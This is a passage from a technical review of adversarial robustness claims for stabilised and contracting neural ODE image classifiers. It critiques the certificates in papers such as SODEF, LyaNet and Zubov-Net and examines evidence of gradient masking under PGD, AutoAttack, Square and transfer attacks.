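The appendix does not address the contradiction. It reports that the consistency loss settles around 0.03 and argues that this alignment is close enough to explain the experimental gains. The conclusion leaves the theory of approximate minimisation to future work. If 0.03 is the squared violation at a typical state, the violation itself is about 0.17. Zubov's equation requires the least decay near the edge of a region, where the guarantee depends on it most. With the paper's quadratic term, the required decay is below 0.17 at any state more than about 2.8 from its class's equilibrium, so $W_y$ could rise there.

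#### A version that works

A threshold below 1 would repair the argument. Choose $\rho < 1$ and define the region for class $i$ as $\{W_i < \rho\}$, which is bounded. If $\dot W_i < 0$ holds on this region and its boundary, except at $c_i$, every trajectory that starts inside stays inside and converges to $c_i$. The regions of two classes then can't overlap, since no trajectory converges to two equilibria. The certified radius becomes

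$$\frac{\rho - W_y(h(0))}{L_\phi L_W}.$$

With $W_y(h(0)) = 0.5$, $L_\phi = 2$ and $L_W = 1$, the published formula gives a radius of 0.25. The corrected formula gives 0.2 for $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.05 for $\rho = 0.6$. The regions would no longer match the full regions of attraction, so Proposition 3 would no longer hold, but the radius does not depend on it. The paper's boundary-sampling algorithm already searches for states where $W_i$ equals a chosen target value, so the change would be small. The difficult part would be proving the inequality throughout the region instead of minimising a loss at sampled states.

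Even with the repaired certificate, applying the network's Lyapunov output layer directly to $h(0)$ would give the same certified radius as solving the differential equation first. The output layer favours the class with the smallest $W_i$. If the perturbed initial state is in the region for $y$, it is outside all the others, so $W_y$ is already the smallest value at time 0. As in the bistable example, the flow makes the output look more confident but does not move the certified boundary.

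### What each argument has to verify

The region arguments replace the pairwise condition with conditions on single trajectories, but these conditions must still hold at states the clean trajectory never visits.

| Argument | Condition | Where it must hold | What the paper checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise exponential bound | Upper bound on the logarithmic norm | All states between the clean and perturbed trajectories | Depends on the paper |
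| Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues | Loss decays at rate $\kappa$, with a known $L$ | All states on perturbed trajectories | Sampled states during training |
| Huang and colleagues | Velocity points inwards by a margin | The boundary of the correct region | The whole boundary, for each certified image |
| Luo and colleagues | Zubov's equation, with known $L_\phi$ and $L_W$ | The whole region of each class | Sampled states during training |

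Huang and colleagues must repeat the boundary check for every image they certify, because the image enters the vector field. In designs where the image only sets the initial state, one proof per class would cover all images. Certifying each image would then only require evaluating $W_y$ at its initial state and dividing by the Lipschitz constants. This takes little computation, but the feature extractor's constant $L_\phi$ then directly limits the radius, as in the pairwise certificate.

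## Attack experiments on stabilised neural ODEs

SONet, SODEF, LyaNet and Zubov-Net have no working certificate for any test image, so the evidence for their robustness comes from experiments that attack the trained networks. These experiments cannot prove robustness, because accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower it. Most of the large gains in the four papers were measured under attacks that follow the gradient of the loss, and most of them shrink a great deal under other attacks.

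### What the attacks measure

Kang and colleagues use the standard distinctions between white-box, black-box and transfer attacks. A white-box attacker knows the network's weights and can compute gradients through it, as in projected gradient descent (PGD). A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts the perturbation on a substitute model and applies it to the target.

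A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so a white-box attack that works properly should do at least as much damage. If a black-box or transfer attack does clearly more, the usual explanation is gradient masking, which means that adversarial images exist but the gradients don't lead to them. Another common sign of masking is that the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step along the gradient, beats an attack that takes many small steps. A third is that accuracy barely falls as the permitted perturbation grows, even though a large enough perturbation could turn the image into a picture of something else.

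An attack that shows these signs is unreliable, but the network may still be somewhat robust. The most credible figure is the lowest accuracy that any valid attack has reached.

AutoAttack, a widely used test, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size (APGD), one using the cross-entropy loss and the other using differences between class scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square, is a black-box random search that changes square patches of the image by the full perturbation budget.

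RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, uses AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Its entry for an ordinary, undefended network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. So an evaluation that leaves an undefended network with substantial accuracy under changes of this size is too weak to measure a defence.

### SONet and its solver

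Huang and colleagues trained SONet only on clean CIFAR-10 images and compared it with a ten-layer residual network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training (training on attacked images). They also tested a network in which only the first layer is a stabilised differential equation. The table gives accuracies for their 64-channel versions at an attack budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). CW is a gradient attack on the difference between class scores, and SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates the gradient by comparing outputs.

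| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| Stabilised first layer only | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| TRADES | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

Under 20 steps of PGD, both stabilised networks look much more robust than the adversarially trained one, and they are also more accurate on clean images. The other attack columns reverse the robustness ranking. SPSA is weaker than PGD on the TRADES network, as expected of a gradient-free attack, but much stronger on SONet. The fall in accuracy from 61.62% to 24.25% with more steps also shows that 20 steps were far too few. On the TRADES network, the extra 980 steps lower accuracy by about half a percentage point.

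The second row is odd if stability is the source of the robustness, because the network with one layer replaced by a stable equation did much better under 1,000 steps of PGD than the network with all its layers replaced. Masking explains this more easily, since every gradient has to pass through the first layer to reach the image. The experiments also set the damping $\gamma$ to zero, but the stability theorem requires it to be positive, so even a correct proof of the theorem would not have covered these networks.

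#### The solver ablation

Huang and colleagues suspected that the numerical solver was affecting the attack results. An adaptive solver chooses its step sizes to keep its estimated error within a set tolerance, so the steps change with the input. They put a stabilised first layer into a larger network, trained one copy with each solver and attacked every copy with PGD. They did the same with an ordinary neural ODE.

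| Model and solver | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilised, Euler, step 1 | 94.41% | 0% | 0% |
| Stabilised, Runge–Kutta (RK4), step 1 | 92.06% | 0% | 0% |
| Stabilised, adaptive Dopri5, tolerance 0.1 | 94.22% | 71.20% | 63.20% |
| Stabilised, adaptive Dopri5, tolerance 0.001 | 94.32% | 63.87% | 46.20% |
| Ordinary, Euler, step 1 | 87.04% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, RK4, step 1 | 87.78% | 0% | 0% |
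| Ordinary, adaptive Dopri5, tolerance 0.1 | 87.41% | 42.69% | 13.14% |

A coarse fixed step can itself destroy the stability of the equation, so the drop from 71.20% to 0% does not prove that the robustness was an artefact of the solver. With no damping and a linear activation, the exact flow preserves lengths, but one Euler step of size 1 multiplies the length of a component that oscillates at frequency $\omega$ by $\sqrt{1+\omega^2}$, which is about 3.2 for $\omega=3$. Huang and colleagues note that this step turns the undamped block into an ordinary residual block. The Euler copy may therefore be fragile only because it no longer approximates a stable flow.

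RK4 is less open to this objection. At $\omega = 1$, one step changes the length by less than 1%, and a step increases the length only when $\omega$ exceeds about 2.83, though some of the trained weights may well be that large. The ordinary neural ODE is a better control, since it has no built-in stability to lose and still follows the same pattern. The adaptive solver also may not have taken much smaller steps. In one example from an ordinary neural ODE with tolerance 0.1, it covered the interval from 0 to 1 in two steps, the first ending at about 0.26.

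With Dopri5, accuracy under attack fell as the tolerance got tighter. This also counts against the stability explanation, because if the differential equation made the network robust, solving it more accurately should help or make no difference. The trend was less regular for the other two adaptive solvers, where the middle tolerance of 0.01 gave the highest accuracy under the 20-step attack.

CW and SPSA are the cleaner test because they attack the same trained network as PGD, with the solver unchanged. They leave little doubt that the PGD figures were wrong. (Huang and colleagues ran them on the smaller networks in the first table, so the 71.20% network has no CW or SPSA result.)

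It is less certain that the adaptive steps caused the masking. Huang and colleagues observed that the first step shifted from 0.262 to 0.244 over 1,000 iterations of an attack, and argue that such shifts corrupt the gradients. But CW also computes its gradients through the adaptive solver, and it reduced accuracy to 0% in three of the four stabilised networks tested, so those gradients must have been usable. CW uses a different loss. When the correct class's score leads by more than about 17, its probability rounds to 1 in single-precision arithmetic, and the gradient of the cross-entropy no longer pushes that score down. A loss based on score differences doesn't have this problem. A sharper ablation would keep one set of trained weights and change only the solver or the loss that the attacker uses.

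### How a stable flow can hide its gradients

Training for stability makes gradient masking more likely, because near an equilibrium real robustness and masking produce the same gradients. If trajectories settle near an equilibrium, a tiny change to the initial state has almost no effect on the final state, so the gradient of the loss is almost zero, as it should be in an insensitive network. But the gradient describes only the effect of infinitesimal changes to one image, and an attacker can make larger changes.

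For the bistable equation $\dot x = x - x^3$, the sensitivity at an input of 0.3 falls from 1.4 at $T=1$ to 0.0017 at $T=5$ and $8\times10^{-8}$ at $T=10$, but the exact robustness radius is 0.3 at all three times. By $T=10$, the exact output rounds to 1 in single precision for every input above about 0.18. An attacker who compares the outputs for 0.30 and 0.29 therefore sees no difference, but would succeed by trying $-0.05$. Square makes jumps of this kind, which helps to explain why it can work where gradient-based attacks fail.

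Small gradients alone don't stop projected gradient descent (PGD), because under a limit on the change to each pixel value, it uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. PGD fails when the true gradient is smaller than the numerical error, because the signs are then arbitrary. The adjoint method, a common way to compute gradients for neural ODEs, can add to this error because it reconstructs the trajectory backwards in time. A flow that contracts at rate 1 forwards in time expands at rate 1 backwards, so over $T=8$ an error in the final state can grow about 3,000-fold.

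A transfer test can distinguish between the two explanations. The attacker crafts a perturbation on a related model with usable gradients, such as the same network with a shorter integration time or without the differential equation, and applies it to the stabilised network. In the bistable example, a perturbation of $-0.31$ found at $T=1$ also flips the label at $T=10$. If the flow had made the classifier insensitive to that perturbation, the transfer would have failed. A failed transfer is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a perturbation that works on one model may not work on another. Only a certificate could establish that the stabilised network is robust.

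### SODEF

Kang and colleagues found that SODEF's accuracy under attack depends on the integration time $T$. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 4.33% at $T=6$ to 78.80% at $T=8$, while its clean accuracy hardly changed.

Their theory requires a "large enough $T$", and at a contraction rate of 1 the two extra units of time would shrink a perturbation another 7.4-fold, so the improvement could be real. It would be a strange one, though, because if the weights are the same at both times, the attacked features of roughly three-quarters of the test images must be on the wrong side of the decision boundary at $T=6$ and back on the right side by $T=8$. Vanishing gradients would produce the same jump in accuracy without any trajectory crossing back.

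The CIFAR-10 results suggest gradient masking. For $T$ between 8 and 10, the black-box Square attack reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack's white-box attacks did. In a separate transfer test, perturbations crafted on another model reduced SODEF's accuracy to 34%, compared with 55.59% under direct PGD. Kang and colleagues raise gradient masking when they discuss this result. Transfer tests in their appendix provide some evidence against masking, but they used a small version with a linear vector field. It is much simpler than the networks behind the headline figures, so the tests are weak evidence about those networks. Kang and colleagues also checked the effect of the solver, but only with FGSM. Given the SONet results, it would be worth repeating that check with CW or a black-box attack.

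#### SODEF on top of adversarial training

The strongest SODEF models use a feature extractor that someone else has already trained adversarially. In their code repository, Kang and colleagues report results on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, for a TRADES network with and without SODEF on top. They kept the TRADES weights fixed.

| Attack | Access | TRADES | TRADES with SODEF |
|---|---|---|---|
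| None | | 85.48% | 85.18% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | White-box | 56.08% | 70.90% |
| APGD, score differences | White-box | 53.70% | 64.15% |
| FAB | White-box | 54.18% | 82.92% |
| Square | Black-box | 59.12% | 62.21% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | | 53.69% | 57.76% |

Square is the weakest of the four attacks on the TRADES network but the strongest once SODEF is added. FAB, which depends on accurate gradients near the decision boundary, becomes almost ineffective with SODEF. SODEF appears to add 15 points under the cross-entropy attack but only 3 under Square.

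In the last row, the combined result for the TRADES network is practically the same as that of the best single attack, so the attacks succeed on nearly the same images. For SODEF, the combined result is 4.5 points lower than that of the best single attack, so each attack misses images that another one breaks. A fifth attack might well lower the figure again.

The Euclidean results look more reliable. At a budget of 0.5, accuracy was 76.02% under Square and 74.35% and 68.55% under the two versions of APGD, so the gradient-based attacks were stronger than the black-box attack, as is usual. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 59.42% to 67.75%. Accuracy under FAB was still 83.15%, which suggests some of the gradients were unreliable here too.

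### RobustBench's re-evaluation of SODEF

Kang and colleagues also put SODEF on top of one of the strongest networks on the RobustBench leaderboard. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 66.58% to 71.28%. RobustBench lists both networks but flags the SODEF result as potentially unreliable and ranks that model by a lower accuracy.

| CIFAR-10, up to 8/255 | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known robust accuracy |
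|---|---|---|---|
| Base network | 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.56% |
| Base network with SODEF | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

The 64.20% comes from adding one more test to AutoAttack, in which APGD crafts perturbations on the base network and transfers them to the SODEF version. The bistable example shows why this test is needed. The added test lowers SODEF's robust accuracy by 7.1 points, more than the apparent gain of 4.7. On the best evidence available, adding SODEF made the network about 2.4 points less robust and 1.5 points more accurate on clean images. SODEF ranks 16th on the list, five places below its base network.

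Kang and colleagues had run a transfer test themselves, with reassuring results. SODEF's accuracy on AutoAttack images generated against the same base network was 73.38%, higher than under direct attack. The TRADES version's accuracy was 61.94% on transferred images and 57.76% under direct attack.

The two evaluations count differently. RobustBench's figure includes only images that survive both the direct and the transferred attack, so it can be well below the figure for either attack alone. The choice of transferred images may matter even more. AutoAttack's public code returns an image unmodified unless the model under attack first classifies it correctly and the attack then succeeds. For the base network, the perturbed share is 92.23% minus 66.58%, or about 26%. If Kang and colleagues used that output, about three-quarters of the images in their transfer test were unperturbed. Their 73.38%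 would then be only about 7 points above the 66.58% that the base network classified correctly under attack. If SODEF also classified nearly all of those images correctly, most of the perturbations that fooled the base network fooled SODEF too.

The RobustBench figure is only an upper bound, because the transferred attack was not designed specifically for SODEF. An attack that was might lower the figure further.

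### LyaNet

Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues tested LyaNet with PGD attacks and reported error rates. The table compares a neural ODE trained in the usual way with one of the same architecture trained by the version of LyaNet that samples states at random.

| Dataset | Training | Clean error | Error, up to 8/255 per pixel | Error, Euclidean size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Usual | 8.66% | 77.9% | 29.85% |
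| FashionMNIST | LyaNet | 7.9% | 46.33% | 25.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | Usual | 18.5% | 75.7% | 38.91% |
| CIFAR-10 | LyaNet | 17.22% | 58.97% | 38.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | Usual | 41.57% | 92.77% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | LyaNet | 41.07% | 91.08% | 81.91% |

On FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing, and on CIFAR-10, LyaNet's training removed a large share of the errors under the per-pixel attack. Under the Euclidean attack, the gain on CIFAR-10 was less than one point. On CIFAR-100 it was small in one norm and slightly negative in the other. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-100 result to the larger hidden state, which has one dimension per class, and to the higher clean error. (LyaNet's first two error rates on CIFAR-100 match those of the ordinary ResNet-18 in the same table to the second decimal, so one of the two rows may contain a copying error.)

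The other version of LyaNet, which penalises violations only along computed trajectories, did not help against the per-pixel attack. Error rose from 88.79% to 91.03% on CIFAR-10 and also increased on the other two datasets. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that coarse time steps break the decay condition, which they had proved sufficient only in continuous time. The failure is also consistent with the robustness theorem, which requires the condition to hold at states off the clean trajectories, where this version does not penalise violations.

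In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the undefended ResNet-18 had an error of 76.44% under PGD, so it still classified almost a quarter of the attacked images correctly. RobustBench's undefended network gets none right at the same budget. The attack therefore missed many adversarial images, and PGD results alone can't establish whether LyaNet's advantage of almost 17 points is a real gain, with fewer adversarial images to find, or a result of worse gradients for the attack.

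### Zubov-Net, with new tests of LyaNet and SODEF

Luo and colleagues re-trained LyaNet and SODEF with a common feature extractor and compared them with Zubov-Net and Proj-NODE, a neural ODE that corrects its vector field so that a learned Lyapunov function always decreases. Their main evaluation uses five white-box attacks. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies for three of these attacks, with the results for budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 separated by a slash. Jitter is an iterated attack that rescales the class scores before computing its loss.

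| Network | FGSM (one step) | PGD (ten steps) | Jitter (ten steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, undefended | 39.66% / 30.99% | 52.48% / 51.97% | 18.30% / 6.90% |
| SODEF | 47.54% / 40.88% | 57.36% / 57.15% | 29.95% / 20.02% |
| LyaNet | 49.30% / 48.08% | 55.23% / 55.16% | 30.28% / 20.55% |
| Zubov-Net | 56.83% / 53.77% | 59.94% / 59.37% | 44.87% / 37.78% |

The PGD column cannot be measuring robustness, because an ordinary ResNet-18 keeps more than half its accuracy, and doubling the attack budget lowers that accuracy by only half a point. For every network in the table, one step lowers accuracy more than ten steps do. Jitter lowers the undefended network's accuracy much further than PGD does, which again suggests a saturated loss, as the CW result did for SONet.

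Luo and colleagues average the results of this evaluation over all five attacks and both budgets. Zubov-Net scores 57.12%, the best earlier method 50.95%, and the undefended ResNet-18 40.26%, so a network without any defence already reaches most of Zubov-Net's score.

The solver is unlikely to be the main cause of the masking here. ResNet-18 has no differential equation to solve. Luo and colleagues also measured similar PGD accuracy at 8/255 for Zubov-Net with an adaptive solver at tolerance 0.1 (58.52%) and with Euler steps of 0.1 (57.89%). So not every neural ODE drops to 0% with a fixed step, as SONet did. Zubov-Net's PGD accuracy also stayed between 57% and 61% for integration times from $T=1$ to $T=10$, without a jump like SODEF's. Removing the consistency loss based on Zubov's equation lowered PGD accuracy by 1.6 points, a difference that is hard to interpret with attacks this weak.

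The more informative tests allow perturbations of up to 16/255. Luo and colleagues ran Square, AutoAttack and a transfer attack using images crafted on an undefended ResNet-18 and an ordinary neural ODE.

| Network | PGD | Square | Transfer | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proj-NODE | 56.77% | 16.89% | 19.70% | 3.31% |
| LyaNet | 55.16% | 16.15% | 22.87% | 4.32% |
| Zubov-Net | 59.37% | 24.91% | 23.11% | 6.84% |

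Both attacks that use no gradients of the target network lower accuracy by over 30 points more than PGD does in every row, which is very clear evidence of gradient masking. Luo and colleagues describe AutoAttack as an adaptive attack, but that term usually means an attack designed for a particular defence, and AutoAttack is the same for every network. An attack designed for Zubov-Net's Lyapunov classifier might reduce the 6.84% accuracy further.

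Zubov-Net still comes first in each column. It leads LyaNet by 8.8 points under Square, 2.5 under AutoAttack and 0.2 under the transfer attack. Since 16/255 is twice the usual budget, a low score here doesn't imply an equally low one at 8/255, and the figures aren't comparable with RobustBench's. Three adversarially trained networks in the same experiment, which are comparable, kept between 12.25% and 25.13% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their clean accuracy was about 3 to 4 points below Zubov-Net's.

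Luo and colleagues also trained Zubov-Net with TRADES. Its accuracy was 88.81% on clean images and 25.81% under AutoAttack, the latter only 0.7 points higher than that of the best of the three adversarially trained networks. Almost all of its robustness therefore came from training on attacked images.

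## Experiments and computed bounds for contracting neural ODEs

A contracting neural ODE has a bound on the distance between any two trajectories, which the Lyapunov-type defences lack, but the reliability of the bound depends on how contraction is obtained. Some researchers use equations that contract whatever the trained weights are. Others compute a worst-case logarithmic norm from the weights and adjust the weights if the norm is too high. The weakest approach adds a penalty to the training loss that encourages contraction but does not guarantee it. All three have raised accuracy on perturbed images, though mostly on small grey-scale images and against weaker attacks than those used to test SODEF and Zubov-Net.

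### Contraction by construction

Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate (2022), in *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs*, use a flow that runs downhill on a convex energy while also rotating:

$$\dot\xi = (J-\gamma I)\left(K^\top\sigma(K\xi+b) + (L^\top L+\kappa I)\,\xi\right).$$

The second bracket is the gradient of the energy, the antisymmetric matrix $J$ rotates the state, and $\gamma$ sets the damping. If the curvature of the energy always lies between $c_1$ and $c_2$, their condition for contraction amounts to

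$$\gamma > \|J\|\,\frac{c_2-c_1}{2\sqrt{c_1c_2}}.$$

They recompute $\gamma$ after each weight update, so the differential equation contracts in the Euclidean norm throughout training.

The guaranteed rate can be tiny. In the MNIST experiments, $L=0$, $\|J\|=1$, $\kappa = 0.0004$ and the equation runs for at most 1.2 units of time. If $\|K\|=1$, $\gamma$ has to be about 25. Where the activation function, $\tanh$, is saturated, only the $\kappa$ term brings trajectories together, at rate $\gamma\kappa = 0.01$. The distance between them there shrinks by about 1% over the run, so the theorem guarantees little more than that distances don't grow.

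The paper's Theorem 1 gives a different rate, $\epsilon$, which is wrong. With $K=L=0$ and the same $J$ and $\kappa$, the theorem allows $\gamma=1$ and $\epsilon=0.5$. The equation is then $\dot\xi = 0.0004\,(J-I)\,\xi$, and its solutions approach each other at rate 0.0004. The error does not affect whether the system contracts, and Theorem 2 gives a correct rate.

The theorem does not cover the tested networks, which are Euler discretisations with step 0.1. With $\|K\|=1$ and $\gamma=25$, one step near the steep part of $\tanh$ multiplies some differences between states by $1-0.1\times25 = -1.5$. The step makes these differences 50% larger, although the differential equation shrinks them. Zakwan and colleagues leave discretisations that preserve contraction to future work.

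They compared the model with a residual network and an undamped Hamiltonian network on noisy MNIST digits. The table gives accuracies for 4, 8 and 12 layers, in that order.

| Network | Clean | Gaussian noise, variance 0.05 | Gaussian noise, variance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 97.0 / 97.3 / 96.9% | 63.0 / 33.0 / 39.1% | 52.6 / 30.6 / 34.0% |
| Undamped Hamiltonian | 94.6 / 95.2 / 95.2% | 31.1 / 60.8 / 26.8% | 26.7 / 49.9 / 23.5% |
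| Contractive Hamiltonian | 92.4 / 89.0 / 89.8% | 81.3 / 86.3 / 85.7% | 77.7 / 81.9 / 81.0% |

The contractive model was between 4.6 and 8.3 percentage points less accurate than the residual network on clean images, but far more accurate on noisy ones. The baselines' accuracies vary erratically with depth, and the averages are over ten noisy test sets rather than over retrained networks. Noise of variance 0.05 moves an image a long way, about 6.3 in Euclidean distance, but in a random direction. The paper doesn't test adversarial attacks, which search for the worst direction.

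#### Keeping the guarantee in the discrete network

Sherry, Celledoni and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs*, deal with the discretisation directly. They point out that no explicit Runge–Kutta method, a family that includes Euler's, preserves non-expansion for every non-expansive flow and every step size. It can do so under a stronger condition on the vector field. For Euler's method with step $h$, the condition is

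$$\langle f(y)-f(z),\,y-z\rangle \le -\tfrac h2\,\|f(y)-f(z)\|^2.$$

If the slopes of $\sigma$ lie between 0 and 1, the flow $\dot x = -A^\top\sigma(Ax+b)$ moves downhill on a convex energy, and its explicit Euler steps are non-expansive whenever $h \le 2/\|A\|^2$. With $h=0.05$, the norm of $A$ can be as large as 6.3. This guarantee covers the discrete steps that the network actually computes, but it ensures only that the distance between two trajectories doesn't grow, not that it shrinks.

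*Dynamical systems' based neural networks* (2022) uses a less restrictive method, alternating contracting steps with expanding ones and limiting the step sizes so that the product of their Lipschitz constants is at most 1. In the tested version, a contracting step of size $h_1$ has Lipschitz constant $\sqrt{1-h_1+h_1^2}$. For $h_1 = 0.5$ this is 0.87, so an expanding step can increase the distance between two states by up to 15%.

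### Bounds computed from the weights

Guglielmi and colleagues let training choose the weight matrix $A$ of $\dot x=\sigma(Ax+b)$ and then correct it. After each gradient step, they compute the worst-case logarithmic norm over all admissible activation slopes. If it is positive, they subtract a small multiple of the identity from $A$ and repeat until it is not. The flow then never increases Euclidean distances, provided that their gradient search has found the true maximum. (The activation function printed in the paper jumps by 0.77 near $-1.8$, which would invalidate the bound, but a later paper by the same group adds the missing constant.)

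The experiments tested the method on MNIST with a 64-dimensional state, $T=1$, and one linear layer before the flow and another after it. The only attack was single-step FGSM.

| Model | Clean | Change of 0.02 per pixel | 0.04 | 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural ODE | 97.07% | 89.27% | 65.59% | 34.30% |
| Corrected weights | 96.84% | 91.88% | 80.49% | 57.69% |
| SODEF | 97.07% | 89.32% | 67.21% | 38.93% |
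| $\dot x=-A^\top\sigma(Ax+b)$ | 93.21% | 81.96% | 63.81% | 35.65% |

The correction lowered clean accuracy by only 0.23 points and raised accuracy at the largest perturbation by 23 points. The model in the last row suggests that the flow's bound alone doesn't explain this gain. Guglielmi and colleagues describe that model's vector field as antisymmetric, but its Jacobian is $-A^\top DA$, where $D$ holds the activation slopes. This matrix is symmetric and has no positive eigenvalues, so the flow never increases distances either. Its worst-case growth factor is 1, the same as the corrected model's, yet it was barely more accurate than the ordinary neural ODE at perturbation sizes 0.05 and 0.06, and less accurate at smaller sizes. The unrestricted linear layers and the margins could account for the difference.

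The effect of step size is also puzzling. Large steps can destroy contraction, and Guglielmi and colleagues write that contraction seems to weaken at a step of about 0.33. But at a perturbation of 0.06, increasing the step from 0.01 to 0.33 raised accuracy from 58.80% to 63.54%. The larger step lowered accuracy only on clean images (from 96.99% to 94.72%) and at perturbations of up to 0.03.

#### Including the linear layers

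In their work on minimal weight perturbation, De Marinis and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. They fix the norm of the first layer $A_1$, set the norm of the output layer $A_2$ to 1, and look for the smallest change to $A$ that lowers the worst-case logarithmic norm to a target $\delta$. With $T=1$, the Lipschitz constant is then at most $e^\delta\|A_1\|$. A positive $\delta$ permits moderate expansion, which they expect to preserve more accuracy than strict contraction.

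Their companion paper on approximation shows how loose the constraint is without such a correction. De Marinis and colleagues computed $\delta \approx 4.65$ for an ordinary MNIST network, so its Lipschitz constant is at most about $104.6\,\|A_1\|$. The network may be much less sensitive than this bound around real digits. FGSM reduced its accuracy from 97.67% to 74.70% at a change of 0.04 per pixel and to 6.20% at 0.12.

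The next table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under the strongest FGSM attack on each dataset. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. "Shifted" is the earlier correction by a multiple of the identity, and "downhill" is $\dot x=-A^\top\sigma(Ax+b)$.

| Dataset and change per pixel | Ordinary | Minimal perturbation | Shifted | Downhill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.12 | 97.7 / 6.2% | 97.7 / 46.9% | 91.0 / 44.0% | 90.2 / 43.7% |
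| FashionMNIST, 0.06 | 88.2 / 10.9% | 88.4 / 44.0% | 84.0 / 46.0% | 83.3 / 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.006 | 74.6 / 32.1% | 76.2 / 47.3% | 75.1 / 43.3% | 75.2 / 41.0% |
| SVHN, 0.012 | 91.7 / 28.2% | 92.2 / 53.3% | 91.6 / 48.2% | 90.7 / 47.9% |

The comparison that appears to show no loss of clean accuracy from the minimal perturbation is unreliable, because De Marinis and colleagues choose $\delta$ by cross-validation separately for each attack size. The 97.7% and the 46.9% on MNIST may therefore come from two different networks, one tuned for clean images and the other for the strongest attack. A deployed classifier has to use one value of $\delta$ for both. Their validation results do show the expected trade-off, with a lower $\delta$ improving accuracy under strong attacks and reducing it on clean images.

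The shifted and downhill models give a better idea of how much non-expansion reduces accuracy. They lost about 7 points of clean accuracy on MNIST and 4 to 5 on FashionMNIST, but at most one on SVHN and none on CIFAR-10. On FashionMNIST, the shifted model beat the unrestricted minimal perturbation at every attack size from 0.02 upwards, although the paper states that the new method outperforms the shifted model. A variant that changes only the diagonal of $A$ did best there, with 53.0% at 0.06.

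The CIFAR-10 attacks are very small. A change of 0.006 is about a fifth of the usual 8/255. All the attacks in the table use a single gradient step. The paper also includes a single-step Euclidean attack, with similar results, but no iterated or black-box attack.

#### A growth bound is not contraction

*Ortho-ODE* (Purohit, 2023) builds the vector field from orthogonal layers, which limits its Lipschitz constant $C$, and draws a parallel between the resulting bound $e^{CT}$ and contraction. Since $C$ cannot be negative, this bound is never below 1 and so cannot establish contraction. Orthogonality does not determine whether a flow contracts, since $f(z)=z$ and $f(z)=-z$ both use orthogonal matrices, but trajectories separate at rate 1 under the first and converge at rate 1 under the second.

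The experiments show no consistent benefit over an ordinary neural ODE. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with and without orthogonal layers was 36.89% and 38.12% under FGSM of size 8/255, 50.78% and 49.18% under PGD of size 0.2, and 11.4% and 12.56% under PGD of size 0.3. If all these sizes are changes per pixel, the PGD attack at 0.2 must have worked badly, because it lowered accuracy less than FGSM, which takes a single step and was less than a sixth of the size.

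### Contraction encouraged by a penalty

In their 2025 work on convolutional neural ODEs, Zakwan and colleagues propose two penalties. One acts on the Jacobian at the states that training trajectories visit. The other acts directly on the convolution filters and takes much less computation, and they use it in their experiments.

Ten ordinary and ten penalised networks were trained on each dataset, and the accuracies are means over each group of ten. The PGD and FGSM attack sizes are changes per pixel, and the noise is Gaussian with the stated standard deviation.

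| Dataset | Training | Clean | Noise 0.2 | FGSM 0.03 | PGD 0.02 | PGD 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98% | 45% | 42% | 63% | 36% |
| MNIST | Penalised | 98% | 79% | 68% | 86% | 66% |
| FashionMNIST | Ordinary | 88% | 47% | 13% | 29% | 11% |
| FashionMNIST | Penalised | 88% | 72% | 28% | 47% | 26% |

The largest gains were 34 points under noise and 30 points under PGD on MNIST, which the paper writes as percentages. Clean accuracy did not measurably fall. Repeating the training was useful because the ordinary networks varied widely. With noise of 0.1 on MNIST, their accuracy averaged 65% with a standard deviation of 23 points, while the penalised networks averaged 94% with a standard deviation of 4 points.

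The attack results seem to show fewer signs of gradient masking than those for SODEF. PGD reduced accuracy slightly more than FGSM, and images crafted on an ordinary neural ODE were less effective than direct attacks, leaving 89.3% accuracy instead of 64.9% at a perturbation size of 0.03. Zakwan and colleagues take this as evidence against gradient masking. The transfer result is only weak evidence, though, and they ran no black-box attack on the penalised network itself. The perturbations are also small for MNIST, where attacks often allow changes of up to 0.3.

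#### How much contraction did the penalty produce?

The networks run only to $T=0.1$ with a target of $\rho=2$. By the paper's definition, differences should then shrink by a factor of $e^{-0.2}$, or 0.82. But its Jacobian condition,

$$-\rho I - (J+J^\top) \succ 0,$$

bounds the logarithmic norm by $-\rho/2$, so the guaranteed rate is half the stated one. The equation $\dot x=-x$, for example, satisfies the condition for $\rho=1.9$ while its trajectories approach each other at rate 1. The correct factor for the experiment is $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.90. Even a network that met the condition everywhere would only have to shrink perturbations by about 10%, which is too little to explain a 30-point gain by itself. The ordinary flows may have expanded differences, or the penalty may have helped in another way, such as by changing the margins.

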